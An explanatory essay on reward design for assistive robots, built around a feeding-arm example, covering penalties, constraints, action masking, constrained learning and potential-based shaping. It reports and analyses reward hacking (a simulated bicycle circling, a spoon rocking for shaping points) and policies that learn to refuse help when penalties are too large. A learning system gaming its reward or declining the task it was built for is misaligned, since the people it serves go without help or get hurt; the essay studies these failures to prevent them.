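# Reward shaping and penalties in assistive robotics

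## Assistive robots and how rewards train them

Assistive robots help people with things that disability, illness or age has made difficult, such as eating, washing, dressing and getting about. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) uses the term "physically assistive" only for robots that help through physical interaction, which excludes robots that coach people or keep them company. Robot arms, fixed to a wheelchair or placed on a table, feed people and sometimes dress or bathe them. Mobile robots guide blind people through buildings, steady someone who is about to fall, or bring medicine. Exoskeletons are powered frames that add force to the wearer's movements. Most of the work in the 87 papers that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed was on navigation, feeding and fetching objects. Much less was on dressing and bathing, although many people need help with these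 tasks.

One of these jobs is feeding, which around 3.5 million people in the United States need help with, according to *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025). One of them might be a woman in a wheelchair whose head shakes with a tremor. She cannot hold a spoon steady, and she speaks slowly. A robot arm on the table has just scooped some yogurt and has to get it into her mouth.

In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a formula that scores the arm's behaviour, rather than writing out the arm's path by hand. A learning program then searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well.

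### Scoring one spoonful

The *state* is the situation at one instant, including where the spoon is and at what angle, how much yogurt it still holds, where the woman's mouth is and whether it is open, and how hard the spoon presses on her lip. The robot observes only part of this, through cameras and a force sensor. An *action* is what the robot does next, typically a small change in the angles of its joints. The *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next action from what it observes. For each action, the engineer's formula computes a *reward*, a single positive or negative number.

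One attempt to bring the spoon from bowl to mouth is an *episode*. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) presented an open-source simulator of six care tasks. In it, the robot acts ten times a second for 20 seconds, so an episode has 200 steps. In a simpler five-step example, the reward formula might give −1 for every step, +10 when the yogurt enters the mouth, and −3 whenever the spoon presses harder than a set limit.

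The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies each reward by a weight that shrinks at every step by a fixed factor γ, between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅

With γ = 0.9, a good spoonful comes out like this:

| Step | What happens | Reward | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm lifts the spoon from the bowl | −1 | 1 | −1 |
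| 2 | The spoon travels towards her face | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | The spoon waits while her head swings past | −1 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 4 | The spoon touches her lower lip, lightly | −1 | 0.729 | −0.729 |
| 5 | The yogurt goes in | −1 + 10 = 9 | 0.6561 | 5.905 |

The plain sum is 5 and the discounted return is about 2.47. If the spoon jabs her lip at step 4, that step's reward falls to −4, which lowers the plain sum to 2 and the discounted return to about 0.28.

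Training maximises the expected return, which is the average return over the episodes a policy would produce. This average can hide occasional harm. A policy that jabs her on one spoonful in ten loses an average of only 0.3 points per spoonful before discounting, however bad the jab is for her.

### The parts of a written reward

The *written reward* is the formula the robot trains on. Its parts serve different purposes, and researchers use the names for them loosely.

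The robot receives the *task reward* for completing the task or making progress in it. If the task reward consists only of the +10 at the end, it is *sparse*. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes sparse rewards as natural to specify and hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, and until it happens to get yogurt into someone's mouth, no episode gives any information about what would have been better. A *dense* reward gives information along the way, for instance a point for every ten centimetres the spoon moves closer to the mouth.

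How much reward shaping matters depends on the task. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study from a different field, an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version received −1 per step and +100 on arrival; the other also received rewards that depended on the direction and size of each move. The first version learned more slowly but ended up performing just as well. A designer may therefore be able to keep the reward formula simple, but only where random movement reaches the goal often enough for learning to start.

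A *shaping term* is an extra reward for progress before the task is done, added to make learning faster. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which the extra reward supplements the task reward and the original objective remains the measure of success. A reward for closeness is therefore a shaping term if nobody would count closeness when judging the finished robot. (One mathematical form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged.) The same reward can also be part of the task reward. Erickson and colleagues reward their simulated feeding robot both for moving the spoon closer and for placing food in the mouth, and they treat the two together as the task reward.

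A *penalty* is a negative term for something unwanted, such as a lost step, a spill or a hard press. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) includes added penalties under "reward shaping", and many engineers do the same. This broad usage blurs a useful distinction. A shaping term is meant to help the robot learn sooner, ideally without changing its finished behaviour, whereas a force penalty should change that behaviour because the woman does not want a spoon shoved against her gums.

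A *constraint* is a limit that the policy must respect, whereas a penalty only lowers its reward. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of rolling a person's body over, uses both. Its written reward has penalties for force (weight 5), for lifting the body (1), for bending the spine out of line (50) and for spin (50). Separately, the system clamps the commanded force at 200 newtons vertically and 300 horizontally. Below those limits, the policy can still use more force if the roll improves enough to outweigh the penalty.

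Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, build a whole caregiving system around this distinction. They write each hard constraint as a function of the state that must never fall below zero, such as

h(x) = distance(robot, human) − d_min

and a filter adjusts the arm's commanded joint velocities so that h stays at or above zero. In their example of a robot cutting food with a knife, d_min is 0.1. The system also has soft constraints, such as not blocking the view of the television, which the filter satisfies when it can and relaxes when it must. A soft constraint is much closer to a penalty than its name suggests. And a minimum distance is no use for the spoon itself, which has to touch the woman for the task to succeed. There the hard limit has to fall on force or speed.

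### Why designers add penalties

If the formula includes only the +10, the rewards sum to 10 for the gentle spoonful in the table, for the one with the jab, and for one that takes the full 20 seconds while the yogurt drips. Discounting favors faster deliveries. At γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is 6.56 for a delivery in five steps and 3.87 for one in ten. At γ = 0.99, the gap shrinks to 9.61 against 9.14. But if the gentle and painful spoonfuls take the same number of steps, their discounted sums are equal at every value of γ, so this reward does not train the arm to avoid her teeth.

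A score that measures only task completion can miss excessive force. For a simulated bathing benchmark, described in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had robots touch, push and scrub the forearm, upper arm and abdomen of a simulated person with soft tissue and joints that give way. One controller, in which a language model picks from a set of scripted motions, completed 102 of 140 runs. When the researchers applied a force limit set at 35% of the published forces at which pain begins (35 newtons on the arm and 21 on the abdomen), only 79 runs still passed. The other 23 had touched the right part of the body and failed only because they exceeded the force limit.

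The same benchmark also shows why gentleness alone is not enough. VoxPoser, a method that uses language models to map out where a robot should move, had a median peak force of 1.46 newtons, against 19.48 for the scripted controller. All of its successes passed the force limit, but it succeeded in only 39 of 140 runs, mostly because the arm pressed too weakly to push or scrub anything. Neither method learned from a reward for these tasks, so the result is evidence about scoring, not direct evidence about training. Still, a reward based only on task success or only on gentleness would be risky.

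Researchers therefore combine several terms in one reward. Erickson and colleagues add penalties to the task reward to represent a person's preferences, including penalties for fast arm movement (weight 0.25), forces above 10 newtons near the target (0.05), spilling on the person (1.0) and food entering the mouth at high speed (1.0). These weights can't be compared directly because they multiply different quantities. The weight for arm movement is five times the weight for force, but the first multiplies a velocity and the second a force. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a later simulator with a similar design, rewards about 1 newton of contact at the mouth. It allots 40 to 50% of the highest reward available per step to preferences about force, speed and repeated poking, so the way the robot feeds someone counts for nearly as much as whether it feeds them.

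All this requires some idea of good behaviour. When a robot feeds someone with a spoon, *efficient* behaviour gets the bite to her mouth without wasted steps, such as detours, hovering or a second trip for dropped food. Efficient behaviour need not be as fast as the motors allow. A *valid action* is one that the situation permits and the task's rules allow. Invalid actions include pushing the spoon forward while her mouth is closed, pressing past the force limit, and moving at all after she has told the robot to stop.

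Whether an action is valid depends on the state. A feeding robot should tilt the spoon at the lips but not thirty centimetres away, so Hinckeldey and colleagues reward an upright spoon far from the mouth and a tilted one close to it. Tremor makes valid actions harder to choose. Erickson and colleagues simulate it by offsetting the head by up to 20 degrees, to alternate sides on successive time steps, so a forward movement that was fine a tenth of a second ago may now jab the person. Waiting is often the valid action, but a penalty of −1 per step reduces the robot's total reward each time it waits.

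### What is written and what is meant

The *intended objective* is what the designer and the woman want, whether or not anyone has written it down. She may want to finish her sentence before the next bite, or may accept a small spill to avoid a spoon that creeps towards her face. A reward is *misspecified* when its best policy is not the one the intended objective calls for. *Reward hacking* is earning more of the written reward in a way that serves the intended objective less well. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells the standard example, a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving towards a goal. The bicycle rode in small circles, collecting reward each time it headed towards the goal, and never reached it. An arm that earns points for every centimetre it moves towards someone's face, and loses none for backing away, could circle in the same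 way without ever reaching the person's mouth.

A bad reward can make a warehouse robot drop boxes, but Nanavati and colleagues point out that failures in robot-assisted feeding can cause choking or cuts. Most people would lean back from a spoon coming in too hard or push it away, correcting for a bad policy without thinking. Someone who needs a feeding robot may be unable to do either, or to speak in time. Studies find that users want to be able to stop the robot at any moment, for instance with an accessible emergency button, which seems clearly right. But a button helps only if the user can reach it, and it doesn't address discomfort too mild or too constant to be worth stopping a meal for.

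Data may not reveal the problem either. Wu and colleagues observe that the people who most need robotic help are the least represented in the datasets from which robots learn. The usual measurements may also miss it. Researchers tend to assume that users want the robot to do well on whatever the study records, such as completion time, but Nanavati and colleagues cite work in which this assumption was wrong.

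### What each kind of evidence can show

Many of the robots that people use have no learned reward. The Obi, a commercial feeding robot, follows manually programmed trajectories and does not adapt to the user's behaviour or the position of the food, according to Padmanabha and colleagues. In the trials in *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), its users worked two switches, one to choose a bowl and one to make the arm scoop and deliver. Other people steer an arm themselves by joystick or head movement, which is called teleoperation. New research systems often work without learned rewards too. Wu and colleagues use a planner to string together skills from a library and run them through their filter. Padmanabha and colleagues use machine learning without a reward, to predict from head movement and throat vibration how many seconds remain until the next bite. Evidence about learned rewards in care therefore comes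 mostly from research prototypes and simulators. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) notes that feeding research has stayed largely in the laboratory, with a few systems tried in homes, offices and cafeterias.

Theory applies most widely, because a theorem about rewards holds for every task that meets its assumptions. A theorem can establish which policies are best under a given formula, but this does not show that training will find such a policy or that the woman would want it.

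Researchers can use simulation to see what behavior training produces. Erickson and colleagues trained each policy on 50,000 simulated attempts of 20 seconds each. Nobody could ask a person to sit through the equivalent, more than eleven days of uninterrupted feeding by a robot that starts out incompetent. A simulator also allows an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one component, such as a single penalty, and compares the results. The weakness is the simulated user, whose tremor is an alternating offset and whose preferences are weights that the researchers chose.

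Only trials with people can show whether the result is comfortable, frightening or annoying. These trials are usually small and often leave out the people the robots are meant to help. Half of the papers that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed involved no participants with disabilities, and some researchers imitated disability with blindfolds or braces. Padmanabha and colleagues evaluated their system with 15 people without motor impairments and two with them, which is enough to reveal a bad failure but not to estimate how common it would be.

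Studies of reward designers examine how engineers choose terms and weights, and how often the resulting formula departs from what they meant. These studies can explain where misspecified rewards come from, but a simulator or trial is needed to show what a given mistake would do when a robot reaches the mouth of someone with a tremor.

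## What a penalty does to the best policy

A penalty works as a price. The best policy pays it whenever the thing it buys earns more, and for a feeding arm that thing is usually time. Suppose the arm loses c points for every step and p points for every hard contact with the woman's mouth. A shortcut saves n steps but adds a probability q of one hard contact. It gains cn points and loses pq points on average, so it is worth taking whenever

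cn > pq

The two sides are equal at p = cn/q, the break-even penalty. The best policy takes the shortcut on every spoonful below this value and never takes it above. With a single shortcut available, raising the penalty makes the arm gentler only if the penalty crosses the break-even value.

### How much delay a hard contact is worth

Suppose a feeding robot receives a bonus of 10 for food in the mouth, with a step cost of 0.1, a contact penalty of 1 and no discounting. A careful feed takes 60 steps and returns 10 − 6 = 4. A quick feed takes 40 steps, always includes one hard contact, and returns 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. The best policy therefore hits the user's lip on every spoonful, even though training has worked correctly. The penalty makes a hard contact equivalent to ten extra steps, or one second of delay at ten actions a second, and the quick feed saves two seconds.

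The break-even penalty is 0.1 × 20 / 1 = 2. If the quick feed causes a hard contact only once in 100 feeds, the break-even penalty rises to 200, because the arm saves 2 points on every feed and is penalized on only one in 100. At that rate, she has about a one-in-three chance of at least one hard contact over a meal of 40 spoonfuls, but an engineer who watches a dozen test feeds will probably see none.

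Multiplying every reward term by the same positive number does not change the best policy. A penalty of 1 can therefore be mild or severe, depending on the step cost, the bonus and the probability of harm.

### When the best policy is not to help

After this calculation, an engineer might set the penalty a little above 200, or at 200 for a round number. If the woman's tremor makes hard contact 5% likely even on the careful route, the expected return of a careful feed is 10 − 6 − 0.05 × 200 = −6. An arm that can stop immediately for a return of zero does better by not feeding her at all.

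With this reward, the arm feeds anyone whose risk on the careful route is below 2% and refuses everyone above that. So it serves people who hold still and turns away people with a marked tremor, who are more likely to need it.

Refusing could be right. At 5% per spoonful, she would suffer two hard contacts in an average meal, and if a hard contact means a broken tooth, a person should feed her instead. If it means a bump she would shrug off, the arm leaves her hungry to avoid a minor harm. Setting the penalty at 200 means choosing between these judgments, even if nobody asked her.

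The rule for ending an episode can reverse the answer, with every reward term unchanged:

| When the episode ends | Careful feed, 5% risk | Doing nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the arm chooses to stop | −6 | 0 | Refuse |
| When she has eaten, or after 200 steps | −6 | −20 | Feed |
| Always after 200 steps, with the step cost running throughout | −20 | −20 | Tie |

In the middle row, if the arm does not feed her, it must wait out the full 200 steps and loses 20 points. It will now feed her at any contact risk up to 12%. The engineer added the step cost to discourage dawdling, but it also determines how much risk of injury the arm accepts before giving up. In the last row, the step cost is 20 whatever the arm does, so it does not affect the comparison. The bonus of 10 balances the expected penalty of 10. Finishing sooner also earns nothing, so the arm has no reason to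 take a shortcut.

Fixed-length episodes can produce odd timing, however. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a walking robot received its main reward at the end of the episode and larger penalties for walking than for standing. It learned to stand still until the last moment and then run. The researchers had to add a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

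Comparing a risky attempt with doing nothing is a simple check on any written reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied it to published rewards for self-driving cars, comparing a car that crashes halfway through its journey with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash a higher return. The paper also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked earned the higher return. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would still earn more than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

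The feeding reward with a penalty of 1 fails the same check, since a careful feed that is certain to cause a hard contact still returns 3, while leaving the spoon in the bowl returns zero. A designer can also calculate the penalty from the highest acceptable risk. If the woman would rather have no robot than one that hits her more than once in 1,000 careful feeds, the penalty should be 4/0.001 = 4,000.

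### Why a bigger penalty may not train a safer robot

These sums describe the best policy, which training may not find. *OptLayer* (2017) reports a simulated arm that never learned to avoid an obstacle when the collision penalty was 20 points. At 1,000 points it collided less, but the penalty discouraged exploration. *Trajectory First* (2025) deliberately set the collision penalty far too high in a button-pressing task, and an existing training method produced policies that never touched the button. An arm that has to put a spoon into someone's mouth could fail the same way. Early in training it is clumsy, so most attempts at contact end badly, and it may learn to avoid contact before it becomes good enough for contact to increase its total reward.

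To avoid this, the self-driving paper suggests either starting with a policy that is already competent, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the robot improves. Either way, the final weight should be the one the designer intends.

Another weakness of a contact penalty is that it does not penalize near misses. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. The penalty was 0.05 for every step and a further 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, so on those two terms avoiding one step of collision was worth four steps of detour. The arm learned to pass about 10 millimetres from the surface. That was enough for pillars of the training size, 30 millimetres in radius, where 92.5% of runs reached the goal without a collision. The success rate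 fell to 69.3% at 35 millimetres and 9.5% at 55 millimetres.

Raising the penalty hardly helped. At 5 points, one step inside a pillar deducted as much as 100 ordinary steps, the maximum length of an episode, yet the average clearance stayed at about 10 millimetres. At 10 points, the clearance rose to 17 millimetres, but only two of ten training runs still succeeded at least half the time with the widest pillars. The penalty is zero at both one millimetre and ten centimetres from the surface, so it does not reward the extra clearance, while the deduction for each step favours the shorter path.

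A penalty that began 80 millimetres from the pillar and grew as the arm came closer did work. Clearance rose to 48 millimetres, and 89.4% of runs succeeded with the widest pillars, though paths were about 19% longer. Hao intends this penalty to change the best policy, whereas potential-based shaping does not change it. A feeding arm could use a similar margin around the cheeks and chin.

### Three published rewards

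The same arithmetic applies to rewards that researchers have used for household and companion robots. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonic Mobile Manipulation*, trained a wheeled robot with an arm to open doors and fridges and to wipe tables in simulated homes. The robot loses 0.01 for every step and another 0.01 for an invalid action, which is one that fails because the robot hits something such as a wall or table. With p equal to c, the rule cn > pq simplifies to n > q, so a bump that is certain to happen raises the total reward if it saves more than one step. A hundred bumps subtract one point in total, while finishing the task adds 20.

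Discounting further favors policies that accept bumps to save time. The robot trains with γ = 0.99, so each step of delay also shrinks the finishing bonus. Within about 300 steps of the finish, that loss is larger than the 0.01 step penalty. Discounting therefore acts as a second step penalty, and here it is usually the larger of the two.

Even so, a robot seldom saves time by bumping into things around the house, because a wall stops it and the failed action wastes a step. *The One RING* (2024), a study of indoor navigation, reports that collisions in its simulator only waste time and that the step penalty alone teaches robots to avoid them. Adding a collision penalty of 0.1 still cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03%. But a lip yields and the spoon keeps moving, so the step penalty doesn't protect a person in the same way. A collision penalty that suits furniture could be badly wrong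 for contact with people.

Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, charged for time more carefully. Their simulated arm sorts six objects onto two tables by colour and shape. It earns 0.4 for each of the first five and 1 for the last, or 3 in all. The step cost of 0.01 begins only after step 18, the fewest steps in which the arm can finish, so necessary work is free. (The arm sees only a camera image, so it has no direct way of knowing when the free steps have run out.)

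The idea also works well for feeding. With 60 free steps, the careful feed returns 10 and the quick feed returns 9, so the quick feed is no longer the better choice, even at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 200 and a 5% risk, the careful feed's return rises from −6 to 0, so refusing to feed no longer gives a higher return.

Misplacing an object subtracts 1 point and ends the episode, so the arm also loses whatever it could still have earned. A mistake on the first object turns a possible 3 points into −1, a loss of 4. But ending the episode also stops the per-step penalty. An arm that did nothing until the 250-step limit would lose 2.32 points, so if rewards are simply added up, an arm that could not sort at all would score higher by misplacing an object immediately.

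Moreira and colleagues trained with γ = 0.9, which reverses the ranking. Most of the idle steps are so far ahead that the discounted penalty for doing nothing is only about 0.015, compared with 0.81 for misplacing an object at step 3. Something similar to the undiscounted case may have happened in Hao's preliminary runs, where collisions ended the episode and the policy trained without the proximity penalty collided every time. Nearly every step loses points under that reward, so crashing early may have reduced the total loss.

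*Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vu and Liu, 2026) makes the boldest claim about a penalty. Its robot rolls beside a walking person, earning 50 points for staying within 0.75 metres of them and losing 200 for coming too near an obstacle. Because the penalty is so much larger than the reward, the paper calls it "an absolute safety override" and concludes that the policy strictly puts safety first.

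Whether that follows depends on whether the episode continues after the penalty. Vu and Liu count a collision as a failed trial when they evaluate the robot, but they don't describe a rule that ends a training episode at a collision. If the episode continues, both terms apply at every step, and the policy acts 30 times a second. One step too near an obstacle then cancels the reward from four steps of good tracking, which take about 0.13 seconds. A robot that squeezes past a chair for half a second loses 3,000 points, but it earns them all back if doing so lets it stay beside its user two seconds longer than it otherwise would. This calculation ignores the reward for closing the gap when the robot is out of range, but a long enough stretch of tracking can still outweigh the penalty.

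If a collision did end the episode, the claim would be much stronger. A robot that was tracking well with ten seconds left would lose 15,000 points of future reward, so the extra 200 would hardly matter.

### Taking the option away

Vu and Liu's robot uses *action masking* as well as a penalty. Its policy chooses among 64 points on an ellipse around the user, but the system first removes any points too close to an obstacle. The policy cannot choose a removed point, however much time it would save.

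*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains how masking works inside a neural network. The network gives each action a score, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities. Four actions with equal scores each get 25%. If one is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, so its probability drops to practically zero and the other three rise to about 33% each. A feeding arm that chose among "advance", "tilt", "wait" and "withdraw" could mask "advance" whenever the user's mouth was closed.

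One experiment compared masking with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid action in a simple strategy game, where the program had to pick a unit and send it to gather resources. On the smallest map, the penalty of 0.01 worked as well as masking, and both returned 40. The penalty of 1 eliminated invalid actions, but the program gathered nothing and returned zero. This is another case of refusal to help, although the program could have learned the task. On the three larger maps, where a random choice was much less likely to be valid, no penalty setting averaged more than 1 point, while masking still returned 40.

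The drawback of masking is that the policy can perform badly without the mask. Huang and Ontañón trained programs with the mask and tested them without it. On the largest map, the return fell from 40 to about 17, and the programs chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) explains that a masked action sends no learning signal through the network, so training never lowers its score. The feeding arm's policy therefore has not learned that advancing on a closed mouth is bad. If the camera mistakes a closed mouth for an open one, the mask lifts and nothing in the policy stops the spoon. A small penalty alongside the mask could help only if the arm sometimes took the invalid action in training.

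Masking suits a short list of actions. For continuous joint movements, engineers can build the limit into the range of commands or correct each command before it reaches the motors. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) built position and speed limits into the available actions and compared this with two penalties, in a task that rewarded fast movement. Neither penalty eliminated violations. The milder one, which began at half the maximum, kept them fairly rare but also discouraged the speed the task rewarded, and the arm with built-in limits moved faster on average.

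Vu and Liu correct commands with a filter like the one in Wu and colleagues' caregiving system. Here h is zero on the edge of an ellipse around the user and positive outside it. Given the controller's proposed velocity u⁺, the filter finds the velocity u that

minimises ½‖u − u⁺‖² subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − δ) h(now)

With δ = 0.5, the robot may use at most half of its remaining margin in one step, so it slows as it nears the edge and does not cross. Within that limit, the command stays as close as possible to the controller's original output.

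Hard limits can also keep a robot from helping. In one simulation, a robot meant to accompany a person succeeded in 86% of 50 trials. In some of the failures, it stopped among obstacles or took a long detour to keep its distance, and lost the person. Within a force limit, like the one in the body-rolling study, a robot can still press harder whenever doing so increases its reward, so a penalty on force is still useful.

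### Limiting the average

A *constrained Markov decision process* states the limit as part of the learning problem. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a separate cost and a ceiling on its expected total. For a policy π, let R(π) be the expected return from the bonus and the step cost, K(π) the expected number of hard contacts per feed, and d the number allowed. The problem is to

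maximise R(π) subject to K(π) ≤ d

The usual method combines the two in a *Lagrangian*, using a multiplier λ that is never negative:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ[K(π) − d]

Training improves the policy for the current λ, measures the contacts, and then adjusts λ with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[K(π) − d])

λ rises when contacts exceed the limit and can fall when they are below it. If λ never changes, the term λd is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which one is best. The remaining objective, R(π) − λK(π), is the ordinary return with a fixed penalty of λ per contact. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the same point in *Position*, describing fixed penalties as the Lagrangian method with η set to zero.

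The feeding example shows what the adjustment adds. Without a contact penalty, the quick feed returns 6 and the careful one 4. Suppose the limit is one hard contact in ten feeds. The best policy within that limit uses the quick feed a tenth of the time and returns 4.2 on average. No fixed penalty makes this policy better than all others. With a penalty below 2, the arm does best by always using the quick feed, which breaks the limit, and with a penalty above 2, it does best by never using it. At exactly 2, the break-even penalty from before, every mixture of the two feeds scores the same, so maximizing the reward won't necessarily lead to the one-in-ten mixture. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same thing for a small problem with a smooth curve, where every penalty weight leads either to a solution that breaks the limit or to one that stays further within it than necessary and performs much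 worse.

An adjustable multiplier does not completely solve this. In the feeding example it would swing around 2, and the arm would alternate between rushing and taking care. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a problem where a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the robot's behaviour over a long run meets the limits and comes close to the best return, but only while the multiplier keeps moving. If the process is stopped, the current policy may not be a good one. They therefore treat λ as part of the state and keep updating it after training. A drawback is that the arm feeding the woman in the wheelchair could grow rougher when it has made fewer contacts than the limit allows.

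The better argument for constraints is that people can check them. A carer could test the claim "at most one hard contact in 1,000 feeds" against a record of meals. Finding a penalty weight that produces the desired result takes trial and error. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, it took seven full training runs to find the weight that would make a network half empty. They point out that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a limit is a visible decision to accept more harm. They accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better, and warn that a system can meet a limit in training but break it on new data.

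The limit in this standard form applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still cause rare, severe events, just as a policy with a high expected return can. Suppose the cost is the force above 10 newtons, and the limit is an average of 0.5 newtons per spoonful. An arm that presses 0.5 newtons too hard on every spoonful meets the limit, and so does one that stays within 10 newtons on 99 spoonfuls and presses 50 newtons too hard on the hundredth.

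Some researchers therefore limit the average over the worst episodes, called conditional value at risk. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the worst 10% to identify policies that meet the safety budget on average but exceed it in bad episodes. On that measure the steady arm scores 0.5 and the erratic one scores 5, so a limit of 1 would separate them. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a mobile robot under a limit of this kind, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends such limits for medical treatment policies, where side effects may be rare and serious. However, the rarest errors still have little effect on this measure. If the 50-newton error came once in 10,000 spoonfuls, it would add only 0.05 to the average over the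 worst tenth.

The strictest approach never allows the robot to exceed its budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that tracks the remaining budget and gives a reward of minus infinity once the robot exceeds it, so no shortcut can make up for the penalty. But if the woman's tremor makes contact possible on every route and the budget is zero contacts, every way of feeding her has an expected return of minus infinity, and the best policy is again to leave the spoon in the bowl. A strict limit on force may still leave a way to feed her, because the robot has more control over how hard the spoon pushes than over whether her head touches it.

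## What theory guarantees about shaping terms and imperfect rewards

A shaping term is supposed to leave the best policy as it was, but the most obvious one for feeding changes it badly.

Suppose the spoon starts 30 centimetres from the woman's mouth and moves at most 2 centimetres per step. The arm earns 10 points for food in the mouth, loses 0.1 for every step, and earns an extra point for each centimetre it moves towards her. Moving away carries no extra penalty. Going straight to her mouth takes 15 steps and gives an undiscounted return of 30 + 10 − 1.5 = 38.5. But a step forward and a step back together earn 2 points and lose 0.2, so each repetition adds 1.8 to the return. With 200 steps available, the best policy rocks the spoon in front of her face for almost 20 seconds and puts the yogurt in her mouth at the end, for a return of about 204.

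The reward for the circling bicycle had the same flaw. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote Randløv and Alstrøm's account from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and the two researchers recognised that their own reward encouraged this. They did eventually get the bicycle to the goal.

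### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

The natural repair is to charge for retreat as much as the arm earned for the approach. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the task reward,

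F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that training already uses. The theorem is that every policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and the other way round, whatever potential the designer chose.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, they are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

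γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each middle potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps it is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the last state has zero potential, or if the task runs forever with bounded potentials so that the last term shrinks to zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Klassen adds that this holds for all policies, not only the best ones, so a policy that was one point short of the best before shaping is still one point short afterwards.

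For the feeding arm, let the potential Φ be minus the distance to the mouth in centimetres. Without discounting, moving from 30 to 28 centimetres earns 2 points and moving back loses them, so the shaping term adds exactly 30 points over any route that starts at 30 centimetres and ends at the mouth. The straight feed still returns 38.5, and the feed with all the rocking now returns 20.1. The difference is due only to the step cost.

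With discounting, the cancellation is less obvious. At γ = 0.99, the step from 30 to 28 centimetres earns 2.28 and the step back loses 1.70, so one round of rocking earns 0.597 after discounting. This is a counterexample to the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward, which Bahrpeyma warns against. But holding still at 30 centimetres for two steps also earns 0.597. In both cases, the arm still has the whole journey to make, and the 30 points of shaping for it arrive two steps later, when they are worth 29.403. Adding the 0.597 brings the total back to 30, so the delay gains nothing overall.

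### What happens when the episode ends

A program can handle the last potential incorrectly without any visible error. In the earlier example with a contact penalty of 200 and a 5% risk of hard contact, a careful feed returned −6 and refusing at once returned 0, so the best policy was to refuse. Adding the distance potential, without discounting, gives feeding 30 points of shaping and raises its return to 24. If the program simply stops when the arm gives up at the bowl, refusing still returns 0. The arm then feeds her despite the 5% risk, although refusing is still the best policy under the written reward.

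The remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, however it ends. Giving up at the bowl then earns 0 − (−30) = 30 points, and refusing again comes out ahead by 6. Those 30 points keep the comparison fair, even though rewarding an arm for giving up looks absurd. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ and notes that the designer has to impose it explicitly if the robot learns its potential during training.

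### Whether other shaping terms can be safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of extra reward may lead to a worse policy, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number. This means that no other form is safe in every possible task, though Bahrpeyma points out that people sometimes misread it as a ban on every other shaping term.

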